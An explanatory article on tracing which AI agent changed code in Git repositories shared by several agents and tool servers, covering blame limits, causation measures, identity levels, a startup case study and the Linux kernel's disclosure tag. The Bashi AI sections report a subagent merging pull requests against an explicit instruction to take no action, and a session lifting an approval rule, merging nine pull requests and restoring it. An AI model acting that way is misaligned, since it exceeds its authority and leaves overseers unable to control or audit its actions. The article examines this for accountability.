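# Which AI agent changed this file? Attribution when several agents and tool servers edit one codebase

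## How agents change files, and what the repository records

In software development, attribution means linking a specific change in source code to whoever made it, with evidence for the link. Programmers often do this when they find a line that makes no sense, or a fault that appeared last week, and want to ask about the edit or undo it. They usually look first in the version control system, the software that stores a project's history.

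Version control dates from a time when the person named on a change had usually typed it. AI agents have made it harder to tell from a repository's history who or what changed a file. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it read files, call tools and act on the results. Several agents can now edit the same code at once, often through separate programs called tool servers and often under one person's account.

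### What Git records

Most software projects use a version control system called Git. A project's *repository* holds its files and the history of their saved states. To work on the project, a developer makes a *checkout*, an ordinary directory containing the files as they were at some point in that history. Any program with the right permissions can write to that directory, and Git records nothing until someone runs a Git command. One repository can have several checkouts on the same machine, and each extra one is called a *worktree*.

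A *commit* is one saved state of the project, stored with a message, a date and a link to the previous commit. According to Git's manual page for `git commit`, users normally run `git add` to copy the current contents of the changed files into a staging area, then `git commit` to record what is in the staging area. Git therefore stores only the states that somebody asked it to store. If one program changes a line at 10:00 and another changes it back at 10:05, a commit made at 10:10 contains no sign of either edit.

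Every commit has a name field for the *author*, who wrote the change, and another for the *committer*, who put it into the repository. The two differ when one developer writes a patch and another applies it, which is the example in *git author and committer* (2016). Git checks neither name. It takes them from environment variables if they are set, otherwise from the settings `user.name` and `user.email`, and otherwise from whatever the computer can supply, such as the login name. The name has no effect on authentication. Most people fill in the two settings once and forget about them, so any program that later commits from that setup uses the same name by default, whether a person or an agent started it.

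The standard tool for attribution is `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, with the author's name and the date. It can follow a line when a file is renamed and, with the right options, when the line is copied from one file to another. Its main gap is that it gives no information about deleted or replaced lines. Git's manual page notes this and recommends other commands for those lines, including a search through past commits for a given piece of text. A newer gap, noted by the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), is that `git blame` can show that a line was modified but not whether a human, an AI or both modified it.

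Developers usually commit to a *branch*, a separate line of commits, and later *merge* it, which combines its changes with those on the main line. If the two sides have changed the same lines in different ways, Git stops so that someone can resolve the conflict. Git checks for these conflicts between commits, so it does not check for them when two programs write to the same file in one checkout. On hosting services such as GitHub, a proposal to merge is called a *pull request*, a page that shows the commits and lets colleagues comment on and approve them.

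### Agents, sessions and tool servers

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the *harness*, supplies the tools and controls what text the model is given. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes one such program, the AI company's coding agent. Asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant code, edit it and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the last result.

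A *session* is one continuous run of an agent with its own conversation history. Two sessions can use the same model and product without sharing a conversation. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts for a bounded task. In Claude Code, a subagent returns a summary when it finishes, but its individual tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, so the parent can report on edits whose details it never had. Claude Code can also give parallel agents separate worktrees, so that they "each edit their own copy of the files" (Anthropic's glossary). This is optional, and many agents share a directory.

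An agent can change files with the tools built into its harness, or it can send a request to a *tool server*, a separate program that carries out operations such as writing a file. The common standard for these requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the 28 July 2026 announcement of a new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

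MCP distinguishes three roles. The *host* is the application a person uses, such as Claude Code. Inside it, each *client* communicates with one *server*, which does the work. Under a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. This sensibly limits what a server can leak, but it makes attribution harder because the server that writes to a file has no access to the conversation that led to the write.

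### The path of one change

When an agent adds a function to a file through a tool server, the model first outputs text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The file has not changed yet. The harness reads the output and, depending on its settings, may prompt a person for permission, though often it does not. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions instead of a person.

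Of the components involved in a change, the harness normally keeps the fullest record. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, called the *transcript*. It also takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version, but the snapshots can miss changes made by shell commands. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the transcript's default retention period as 30 days, with exceptions, and describes the file as unencrypted text in an internal format that changes between releases. The transcript is also stored outside the repository, so a colleague who downloads the project does not get it.

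Next the client sends the request to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the request contains a request number, the method `tools/call`, the name of the tool and the arguments. A request to save a file can have just a path and the new text as its arguments.

The request contains little information about its sender. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so each request is self-contained. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) allows a client to mix unrelated requests on one connection and prohibits a server from assuming that two requests belong to the same conversation because they share a connection. Every request must state the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client's name and version are optional and self-reported, and the protocol does not verify them. Even when accurate, they identify a product, not a session. The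 announcement's sample request gives "my-app", version 1.0, and a second session of the same program would send the same two values. A request can also include a trace identifier, which monitoring software uses to group related operations, but the protocol does not require one.

The server then carries out the request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server as an independent operating-system process that uses its own credentials. The systems behind it, including file systems, receive the server's identity but not the requesting agent's. Some servers log the requests they receive, but each server's developer decides whether to keep a log and what to record in it.

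The MCP project's own file server has a `write_file` tool that takes only a path and the complete new content. It replaces an existing file without warning, according to Glama's *write_file*, an entry in an online catalogue of such tools. A second tool, `edit_file`, changes particular lines and leaves the rest as they were. The extension in Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026), which lets Claude work with files on a user's computer, runs on the same server and offers both tools.

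After the server writes the file, the disk holds the new contents and some metadata. The file server has a tool for reading this metadata, which AgentSUMO's *Filesystem MCP Server* lists as size, modification time and permissions. None of these identifies the agent. The next save overwrites the contents, and the previous version is lost unless another layer kept a copy.

Git works from the disk, the stage that keeps the least information about who made a change. When someone runs `git add` and `git commit`, Git stores what the disk holds at that moment and adds the author and committer names from its settings. An agent can also leave a *marker*, a line in the commit message or pull request that names it. Claude Code instructs its model to add such lines, and a user can change or remove them in the settings. The pull request records which accounts opened, reviewed and merged it. If the agent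 worked through a person's account, that person's name appears there too.

### The client.py example

An invented example shows what can go missing. Dana, a developer, has one checkout of a project. Line 12 of the project's `client.py` file sets a network timeout of 30 seconds. Two agents, A and B, are working in the checkout in separate sessions. Both change files through the same file server, F, which offers the two kinds of write just described and can also run a formatter, a program that tidies code layout without changing what the code does. Both agents have read `client.py` as it stands in the latest commit, version 0.

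| Version | How it came about | Line 12 | New function at lines 40 to 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The latest commit, which A and B have both read | 30 | Absent |
| 1 | A has F change line 12 | 60 | Absent |
| 2 | B, still working from version 0, has F save the whole file | 30 | Present |
| 3 | F runs the formatter, which rewraps the new function | 30 | Present, with different line breaks |

B then commits version 3 under Dana's account. The commit lists Dana as both author and committer, and its message contains no marker.

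The change from version 1 to version 2 does the damage. B's task had nothing to do with the timeout, but B added a function to the text it had read earlier and sent the whole file to F, with 30 still on line 12. F wrote exactly what the request contained. Programmers call this a *lost update*, where one writer's edit disappears because another saves a version based on an older copy. Some harnesses offer some protection. Claude Code, for instance, adds a note to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk, but B gets no such note.

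The new commit contains only the added function. `git blame` shows Dana's name and the commit date beside lines 40 to 55. For line 12, it still shows the older commit that first set the timeout to 30. Searching past commits for a timeout of 60 in this file finds nothing, because no commit ever contained one.

So the history records neither A's edit nor its loss. A may have told Dana that the timeout was now 60, which was true at the time. If requests keep failing after 30 seconds, Dana will probably suspect that A never made the edit, and the repository will seem to confirm it.

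In the example, Git records Dana as the author of the new function, although Dana typed none of it. Git does not show who undid A's edit, because its history does not contain that edit.

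## What it means to have changed a file

When Dana asks which agent changed `client.py`, Dana might want to know who last wrote the characters now in the file (the *last writer*), who first introduced the code (the *originator*), or whose action led to the outcome (the *cause*), which here is that requests fail after 30 seconds. Often one agent is all three, but not for line 12, which sets the timeout. B is the last writer, because B's request contained the whole file. The 30 originated in a commit that predates both agents' work. B is also the cause, because B's save is why the timeout is 30 instead of 60, yet `git blame` shows the older commit.

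Two other roles are easy to confuse with these. The *executor* is the program that physically made the change, here F. The *decider* is whoever accepted the change, such as a colleague who approves a pull request. Neither necessarily chose what the change would be.

### When the last writer is the wrong answer

The name that `git blame` gives is enough to attribute a line that somebody wrote once and nobody touched again, but it is less reliable for lines with other histories.

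A deletion leaves no line to look up. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed lines that agents and people had added to open-source projects and recorded the first later change to each. Between 36% and 41% of those changes, depending on who had added the lines, deleted the line or its whole file. `git blame --reverse` works forward from an old commit and shows the last commit in which each line still existed, so the next commit is normally the one that deleted it. It cannot find A's 60, which never reached a commit.

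Suppose A had committed the 60 and Dana had then reverted that commit, which in Git means adding a new commit that undoes it. Line 12 would read 30 again, but `git blame` would show Dana's revert as its last change. With `--ignore-rev`, Git can skip a commit as if its changes had never happened and attribute the line to the previous commit that changed it or its neighbours. Skipping only the revert would therefore point to A's commit, even though the line no longer contains anything A wrote, so Dana would have to skip both commits.

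Moving code can make the mover look like the writer. If a commit swaps two blocks in a file, plain `git blame` typically credits one block to its earlier commit and the other to the commit that swapped them. The option `-M` corrects this, and `-C` also follows lines from other files changed in the same commit. Both ignore blocks below a minimum size, by default 20 letters and digits for moves within a file and 40 for moves between files. If line 12 reads `timeout = 30`, it has only nine, so neither option follows it when it moves alone. Duplicate lines also cause errors. Rahman and colleagues used both options to track lines and checked a sample by hand. Of the 34 modified lines that the tracking missed, 24 had an identical line elsewhere in the file.

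The `-w` option makes Git ignore whitespace when it compares versions, which takes care of new indentation. But Git compares line by line, so `-w` does not help when a formatter breaks one long line into two, as F's formatter did with B's function. This makes no difference in Dana's history, because no commit contains the function as B first wrote it. The option also does not help when a formatter changes quotation marks. A project can instead list its reformatting commits in a file and have Git skip them. Git then has to find an earlier commit for each line they changed, and it can mark the lines it cannot match to one.

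Edits that change only formatting are common. Rahman and colleagues found that 18.8% of the changes to a line's content touched only whitespace. In one project, a commit restyled 128 lines to pass an automated check. Those lines had been written by Devin, which its vendor describes as an autonomous software engineer. After a commit like that, plain `git blame` shows whoever restyled the lines.

No `git blame` option separates two authors within one line. If Dana renames a variable in B's function and commits the result, `git blame` shows Dana's commit on every line that mentions the variable. Making `git blame` skip the commit would also hide anything else Dana changed in it. Pull requests can also mix authors. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit of 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. The auditor judged the substantive changes to be the agent's in 67.1%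 of them, mixed in 21.8% and a person's in 6.2%, and could not classify the rest.

### Lines, blocks and pull requests

How much an agent changed depends on what one counts. In the client.py example, there is one commit, under Dana's name, but there are three saves to disk, by A, B and the formatter. If one counts new lines that survive, B has sixteen and A has none.

On real projects, the choice of unit can reverse a finding. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know why studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. They tracked 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, following each line until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. The pull requests came from AIDev, a dataset that identifies agents' work from clues such as branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. They then varied nine choices, including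 how to follow a line through later commits, what to count as a modification, which unit to use and how to calculate the uncertainty. They fitted 88 combinations of these choices for the central comparison.

The main result is a *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely agent and human code are to be modified at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means the agent's code lasts longer than human code before someone modifies it. The estimates below exclude third-party and machine-generated files. A *hunk* is a block of consecutive added lines.

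| What counts once | Devin | 95% interval for Devin | Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 | 0.89 |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 | 0.72 |
| Each hunk | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 | 0.83 |

So Devin's code looks slightly longer-lived than human code when counted by line, but much shorter-lived when counted by pull request. Most of the difference comes from one of Devin's 412 pull requests. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and later commits modified only 4.8% of them, so it raises Devin's survival rate far more in the count by line.

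Only the hunk estimate for Devin is statistically distinguishable from 1, and there are reasons to doubt even that. Across repositories, 15 of Devin's 22 combinations showed its code modified sooner, but this analysis treated every line as independent evidence, and a single commit often changes many lines at once. When the researchers allowed for this, three such results remained, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. When they compared code only within the same repositories, no combination showed a difference. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's and human code, so this comparison could detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

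The estimates for the other four agents were more consistent, falling below 1 in 42 of 44 combinations, mostly because of GitHub Copilot. A bad choice of unit therefore does not always produce a wrong answer, but a reader who sees only one unit cannot tell whether it has.

What counts as a modification also matters. Rahman and colleagues compared a definition that counts any edit to a line with one that counts only edits to the code's structure and ignores formatting, names and values. The stricter definition changed the size of the effects but not their direction. It is a sensible way to filter out restyling, but it would also filter out the edit Dana is looking for, in which A changed one value from 30 to 60.

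### Who opened it and who wrote it

Whoever opens a pull request may not have written all its commits. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, started from 6,774 merged pull requests by the same five agents, also from AIDev, and looked for later pull requests that fixed something in them within 30 days. Two people labelled a sample of the candidates, and a language model then classified the rest. The researchers checked the model's output and found a precision of about 90%.

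This gave 263 verified fixes. The same agent that introduced the fault opened 69.6% of them, a person opened 27.4%, and a different agent or bot opened 3.0%. "The same agent" means the same product, so if one Copilot session introduced a fault and another session, with no memory of the first, fixed it, the study counts that as Copilot fixing its own work.

The commits inside the pull requests are harder to assign. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's Codex out of this part because, although its pull requests are recognisable, its commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login and fewer than 2% carry a marker. Among 3,940 merged pull requests from the other four agents, 54.1% consisted entirely of commits that the researchers could identify as an agent's. In the rest, at least one commit came from someone or something else, or from the agent without a marker. The method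 counts unmarked agent commits as human, so 54.1% is a minimum.

Rahman and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about who maintains agents' code. In their data, people made 87.7% of the commits that later modified it. But they counted every modifying commit by its author, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted verified fixes by who opened the pull request, so the two results can both be true. For instance, people made most of the later changes to Devin's code, but when an agent made one, it was Devin in 85 of 88 cases. Codex may also explain part of the gap, since a rule based on commit authors would count its commits as human.

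### What caused the outcome

Dana started with failing requests, and the name on a line may be irrelevant to those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the *but-for* test as the dominant test for cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Under this test, an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

B's save is a cause of the 30-second timeout because line 12 would read 60 without it. A's edit is not a cause, since the line would read 30 anyway. This test usually identifies more than one cause. Here, F's write and Dana's decision to start B's session are also causes.

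The but-for test fails when either of two agents would have made the same edit. Suppose Dana has asked agents A and B to raise the timeout to 60. A makes the edit first. B then opens the file, finds 60 on line 12 and leaves it alone. Without A's edit the line would still read 60, because B would have changed it. Under the test, A did not cause the new value, and neither did B, which wrote nothing.

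Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repairs the test by holding some facts fixed. The starting point is a model: a list of variables, such as whether A edits the line, with equations for how some depend on others. An event X = x is then a cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- Both the event and the outcome actually happened.
- For some set of other variables W, possibly empty, the outcome fails when X takes a different value and everything in W stays at its actual value. W is the *contingency set*.
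- No smaller part of the event would do. (Otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.)

In the example, the contingency set is the fact that B did not edit the line. If we hold that fixed and remove A's edit, line 12 reads 30, so A's edit is a cause of the 60. B's readiness to make the same edit is not a cause, because A did make the edit and, given that, nothing about B affects the line.

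Halpern changed the definition to allow only actual values in the contingency set. The original definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, also let an investigator set other variables to values they never had, which produced some strange causes. For example, if one man loads a gun that nobody fires, and a prisoner dies from a shot from another gun, loading the unfired gun counts as a cause of the death.

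The cause is different if both agents act. Suppose A turns off certificate checking in `client.py` and B turns it off in a settings file, and either edit alone leaves connections unprotected. Both edits happened, so holding the facts fixed cannot remove either one. Under Halpern's definition, the pair of edits is the cause, and each edit is only part of it. Courts are stricter with people in that position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two culpable defendants are each liable if each one's act was enough by itself. If one act pre-empts another, as A's edit pre-empted B's in the earlier example, only the first counts.

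The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. An investigator could add one for "A's edit alone removed the protection" and another for "B's edit alone removed it". Both are false, and holding them fixed makes each edit a full cause. Halpern considers this a strength, because a model should contain the details its user cares about. He also says there is no convincing way to show that any such definition is the right one. Two careful investigators with the same logs can therefore disagree, so each needs to publish the model along with the answer.

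### Removing one agent at a time

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a design for recording what agents do and a numerical measure for cases with several agents. They are worried about *attribution laundering*, in which an act is spread over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them would change nothing. The measure compares the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing them one at a time.

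Let v(S) be the drop in the probability of the harm when an investigator replays the events without the agents in S and lets the others react. The measure, which Sardianos and colleagues call the *synergy residual*, is:

ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents)

In the certificate case, removing both agents prevents the harm, so v(all agents) = 1. Removing only A leaves B's edit in place, so v(A) = 0, and v(B) = 0 for the same reason. The result is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

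Suppose a two-step pipeline in which A writes a faulty change and B releases it, and the harm needs both steps. Removing both agents prevents the harm, and so does removing either one, so the result is (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. For a pipeline of n agents, all of them necessary, the result is 1 − n.

If one agent did everything and the others had no effect, the result is 0, but other arrangements also give 0. Suppose the harm needs A and either B or C. Then v(A) = 1, while v(B) and v(C) are both 0, and the result is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. This is the same result as if A had acted alone, so the measure does not capture the redundancy between B and C. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's behaviour on such mixed structures is unstudied, and they warn against reading 1 − ρ as the share of harm due to individuals.

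The measure's result can depend heavily on how the investigator words the harm. In the client.py example, if the harm is that line 12 reads 30, removing both agents does not prevent it, because the line read 30 before they started. The denominator is then 0, so the measure does not apply. If the harm is that A's edit was lost, removing either agent prevents it, and the result is −1, as in the pipeline.

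To get these numbers, an investigator has to rerun the incident without certain agents. For two agents, that means replays without A, without B and without both, usually many of each because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Sardianos and colleagues would record the random seed and sampling settings, the exact model versions and every tool response in advance, so that the replay uses the recorded responses instead of calling real systems. They concede that the effects may be impossible to estimate with a commercial model that its provider can update without notice, and that an investigator should then make no causal claim.

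The paper describes an architecture, not a working system, and reports no field test of the measure. It calls the measure uncalibrated, so nobody yet knows what value should count as evidence of laundering.

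## Agent identity: account, product, model and session

Replaying an incident without agent A only makes sense if the investigator can tell A apart from B. In the client.py example, A and B are two agents because they run in separate sessions. But both use Dana's account and could be running the same product with the same model, in which case counting accounts, products or models would give only one agent.

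"The same agent" can refer to any of five levels, and the one that matters depends on why someone is asking.

| Level | What its members share | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A login and its permissions | Revoking access |
| Product | A harness, such as Claude Code | Comparing products |
| Model version | One trained model | Comparing models, or finding code from a model with a known fault |
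| Session | One conversation history | Finding out why the agent made a change |
| Subagent | One bounded task, with its own conversation | Finding out why, when a session delegated the work |

None of the five is enough to assign blame. Blame usually falls on a person or a company, so it depends on who accepted the change and who gave the agent its permissions.

The levels also do not nest neatly. One account can run several products, and one session can use several models.

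### Hard cases

Suppose A and B run the same model. A study comparing models would rightly treat their work as one model's output. But only B's session can help Dana find out why line 12 reads 30, because its history contains the old copy of the file that B sent back. A could only guess at the reason from the code. If Dana revoked B's credentials, which all three share, she would shut out A and herself as well.

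A resumed session is harder to identify. Dana closes B on Monday and reopens it on Tuesday, when the harness starts a new process and loads the saved conversation. This counts as the same session for finding out why B made an edit, since the model's only memory of Monday is the saved text. However, harnesses often replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, so the reasons for an early edit may be missing. Dana could also open the saved conversation twice, creating two sessions that share Monday's history but continue separately on Tuesday. She could use either one to explain a Monday edit, but only one of them made any given edit on Tuesday. Each reopened copy therefore needs its own identifier, with a link to the conversation it continues.

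Dana might also switch models partway through B's session. Suppose one model reads `client.py` at the start, and another later adds the function and sends the whole file to F. The second model wrote the function, but the out-of-date copy entered the conversation when the first model read the file. A marker that names the model in use at commit time would credit the second model with everything, so the record has to give the model version for each step.

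If B hands the job to a subagent, the actor depends on how much B specified. B is the actor if it dictated the text of the function, but if it only asked for a function that retries failed requests, the subagent is the actor because it chose the code. In both cases the details are in the subagent's transcript.

A subagent can also do something its parent ruled out. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an incident on 19 August 2026 at Bashi AI, a London startup. A session had started a subagent to do research, with an explicit instruction to report back and take no action. The subagent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out from a routine query, not from the subagent's report. GitHub's record shows only the account, and a record of sessions would identify the parent, which had instructed the subagent not to act.

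### The Bashi AI study

Adam Manji, Bashi AI's technical lead, was preparing the company for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects customer data. The auditor would want to know who had approved each change. Under the company's rule, a pull request could be merged into the main branch only after an account other than its author's had approved it and a required test had passed.

All three people on the engineering team used agents, none of which had its own GitHub identity. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account, which the study calls the lead account. Some sessions wrote code, one ran the merges, and another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals.

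Manji studied all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026.

| How the pull request appears on GitHub | Number |
|---|---|
| Has an agent marker | 229 |
| Opened from the lead account, no marker | 428 |
| Opened from an engineer's account, no marker | 66 |
| Opened by a bot that updates third-party libraries | 63 |

Markers alone show agent involvement in 29% of the pull requests. Manji also counts the lead account's 428 unmarked pull requests, which brings the share to 84%, because sessions opened nearly all of that account's pull requests. The transcripts support this, as they contain the commands that opened 330 of the account's 342 unmarked pull requests from the period they cover. Agents may also have worked on the engineers' 66 unmarked pull requests.

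To find out who had submitted approvals and merges, Manji searched the transcripts for the commands used to do so, including calls to GitHub's command-line tool, direct requests to GitHub's API, and the team's own scripts. Manji then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it, within ten minutes for a direct command or four hours for a script that waits for tests. The transcripts went back only to 14 September because Claude Code had deleted the older ones.

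A hand check found that all 15 approval matches and 14 of 15 merge matches were correct. The incorrect match credited a merge to an agent command that had been stopped, when a later agent command had performed it, so it did not mistake a person's work for an agent's. These samples are small, and 15 correct out of 15 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in five.

The team began working under the approval rule on 28 September. From then until the study ended, the lead account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and agent sessions submitted all of those approvals. The account also made 317 merges. Sessions issued the merge command for 262 of these and set up automatic merging for another 24. One-off agent scripts made 24 more, and Manji found no command for the other seven.

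During the first days, administrators sometimes switched the rule off. It stayed on from 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main branch after that date, excluding the library bot's, had a valid approval and a passing test. For 71 of them (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through the lead account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also had markers showing that an agent had worked on it, but GitHub's record looked the same as if one person had checked another's work.

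Some of the approvals passed on a decision by Manji at Bashi AI, while in other cases Manji had left the decision to the session. Manji kept no record of which were which, and according to the study, the decisions cannot be reconstructed now. The transcripts identify the session that submitted each approval, but not whether the session or Manji made the decision.

Agents also contributed to the engineers' approvals. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post the review. GitHub records such an approval the same way as one from someone who read every line, or one from a session that nobody supervised.

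Sharing an account also gave the agents Manji's administrator rights. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session removed that restriction, merged nine pull requests together with its subagents, and then restored it. Agent sessions had issued every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. (Changes made through GitHub's website would not appear there.)

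The study is limited to one company, one repository and three people, and the period when the rule stayed on lasted two weeks. The account studied was Manji's own, and Manji had directed the agents and chosen which incidents to write down. The transcripts came only from Manji's machine, so Manji could not check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' 259 approvals. The figure of 86 out of 86 also reflects how Manji had set up the work, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is elsewhere. The study does show that a review rule can be satisfied every time even though its records don't establish whether a person decided anything.

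### Markers and the Linux kernel

Markers are the simplest way to name an agent, but they are easy to leave out. At Bashi AI, only some sessions added them, and the engineers marked their agent-assisted work inconsistently. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence of who wrote the code.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried to make markers a rule. Discussion started in July 2025. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, first disclosed the use of a language model with a `Co-developed-by` line, and another developer suggested a new tag such as `Assisted-by`, according to LWN, a news site that covers the kernel. The version of Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* for Linux 7.1 asked contributors for a line in this format:

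`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The tools were optional entries for specialised analysis programs. Contributors were not supposed to list ordinary ones such as compilers and text editors.

In the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model (Corbet, 2026). If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, developers could find the commits the ruling might affect. They could do the same if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not predict whether either would ever prove useful.

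Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, wanted to reduce the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`. He argued in his original proposal that this would still alert reviewers who wanted to take special care with such code. The version of the patch that Corbet circulated in July 2026 included the further argument that naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave developers little or no useful information. Chehab (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes Theodore Ts'o's practical objection that some developers might be using unreleased products whose names were not public.

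The documentation used the shorter form by September. Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested a variation in reply to Corbet's patch, and the formats give readers different information.

| Marker | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` | The product and model version |
| `Assisted-by: LLM` | That a language model helped |
| `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | Which parts of the work it helped with |

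None of these identifies a session, so none would help Dana find the right transcript.

Few contributors followed the rule. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports LWN's count that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, about 10%, had the tag. At a meeting of maintainers on 8 October, one of them guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. The first percentage measures changes and the second measures people, so they are not directly comparable, but the maintainers agreed that many people were leaving the tag out.

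Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. One participant in the July thread argued that the rule was unenforceable and penalised honest contributors, since others could deny using a model and nobody could definitely prove otherwise. Another replied that concealment also has a downside, because maintainers trust deceptive contributors less. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing `Assisted-by` lines from patches before applying them, so markers could also disappear after submission.

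Attendees at the October meeting agreed to drop the tag. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included a request for it. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing the tag, although he had argued in July that it was already useful in areas of the code he maintained.

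Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. Attendees at the meeting suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That helps reviewers when the patches arrive. But a cover letter is not automatically part of any commit, so someone investigating a line two years later would have to find the email in the mailing-list archive.

### Bot accounts and signed commits

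A marker can be wrong or missing because nothing checks it. An account is harder to fake, since the hosting service requires a login. A team can therefore give agents a *bot account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If Dana's agents had one, GitHub would show their approvals separately from Dana's, and she could revoke their access without losing her own.

A bot account does not by itself ensure that a person approves each change. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so an agent's approval might still count toward the required reviews. Manji suggests requiring approval from a *code owner*, someone named in a file that lists who is responsible for which code, and listing only people in that file. The bot could comment on and review changes, but its approval would not satisfy the rule. Bashi AI had not tested this when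 the study ended, and its agents were still using the lead account.

GitHub applies a different safeguard to its own coding agent. An approval from the person who requested the work does not count towards the required reviews. Otherwise, one person could request a change from the agent and approve it alone, and the record would still show two accounts.

Neither arrangement distinguishes A from B if they share a bot account. Dana could give each agent its own account, but managing one for every session would quickly become impractical.

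Teams can also have Git attach a cryptographic signature to each commit, made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key was used to sign that exact commit. The signature is much harder to forge than the author field, but it proves only that someone or something used the key. If B can sign with Dana's key, B's commit passes the check as Dana's.

Separate signing keys would help if each agent could reach only its own, but two agents running under the same login on one computer can often read each other's files. A signature also covers the whole commit, no matter who wrote each part. If A's 60 had still been on line 12 when B committed the file, B's signature would have covered A's edit too.

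Manji also proposes putting a session identifier in every review and merge message. This would save an investigator a lot of searching, but an identifier that the agent writes itself is only the agent's assertion. B could copy A's identifier from an earlier commit message, and neither Git nor GitHub would detect it. An identifier is stronger evidence if it is tied to a login that only that session can use, or if it leads to a transcript containing the command in question. A record of who decided has the same weakness. It is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a person's approval from an account that no agent can access.

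### Who is the author?

Some developers think the person who directs an agent is the author and the agent does not belong in the commit record. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, takes roughly this view. When another developer argued for keeping some form of disclosure, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up his compiler and write in assembler, according to Linux Stans. Torvalds thinks contributors have to understand their code, whatever tools they used to write it.

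The Linux kernel's rules on responsibility are consistent with this. Contributors add a `Signed-off-by` line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The line is ordinary text, not a cryptographic signature. The kernel documentation prohibits agents from adding it because only humans can legally make that certification. The human who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for it. This rule remained in place after the removal of `Assisted-by`.

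Attributing a change to a person makes practical sense because a person can lose the project's trust and can still answer questions next month, when the session may have been deleted. It is hard to say how much AI help should require disclosure. LWN reports that Levin asked whether using code completion does, while another developer suggested drawing the line where AI creates an algorithm.

Others want the record to name the agent. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that, without the tag, nobody will easily be able to tell whether language models introduced a serious defect. The complaint is fair, but the tag did not help much with that either. Suppose 4% of AI-assisted changes contain a fault, compared with 2% of other changes, and 60% of the untagged changes were AI-assisted. The fault rate among untagged changes would be 3.2%, so comparing them with tagged changes would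 show a gap of 0.8 percentage points instead of 2. A search for every commit by a particular model would similarly find only those whose contributors had disclosed it.

Much of this dispute comes from using "author" for both the person who answers for the change and the agent that produced the code. The purpose determines whether to identify the agent by product, model version or session. A commit can record both the person and the agent, with Dana in the author field and B in a marker.

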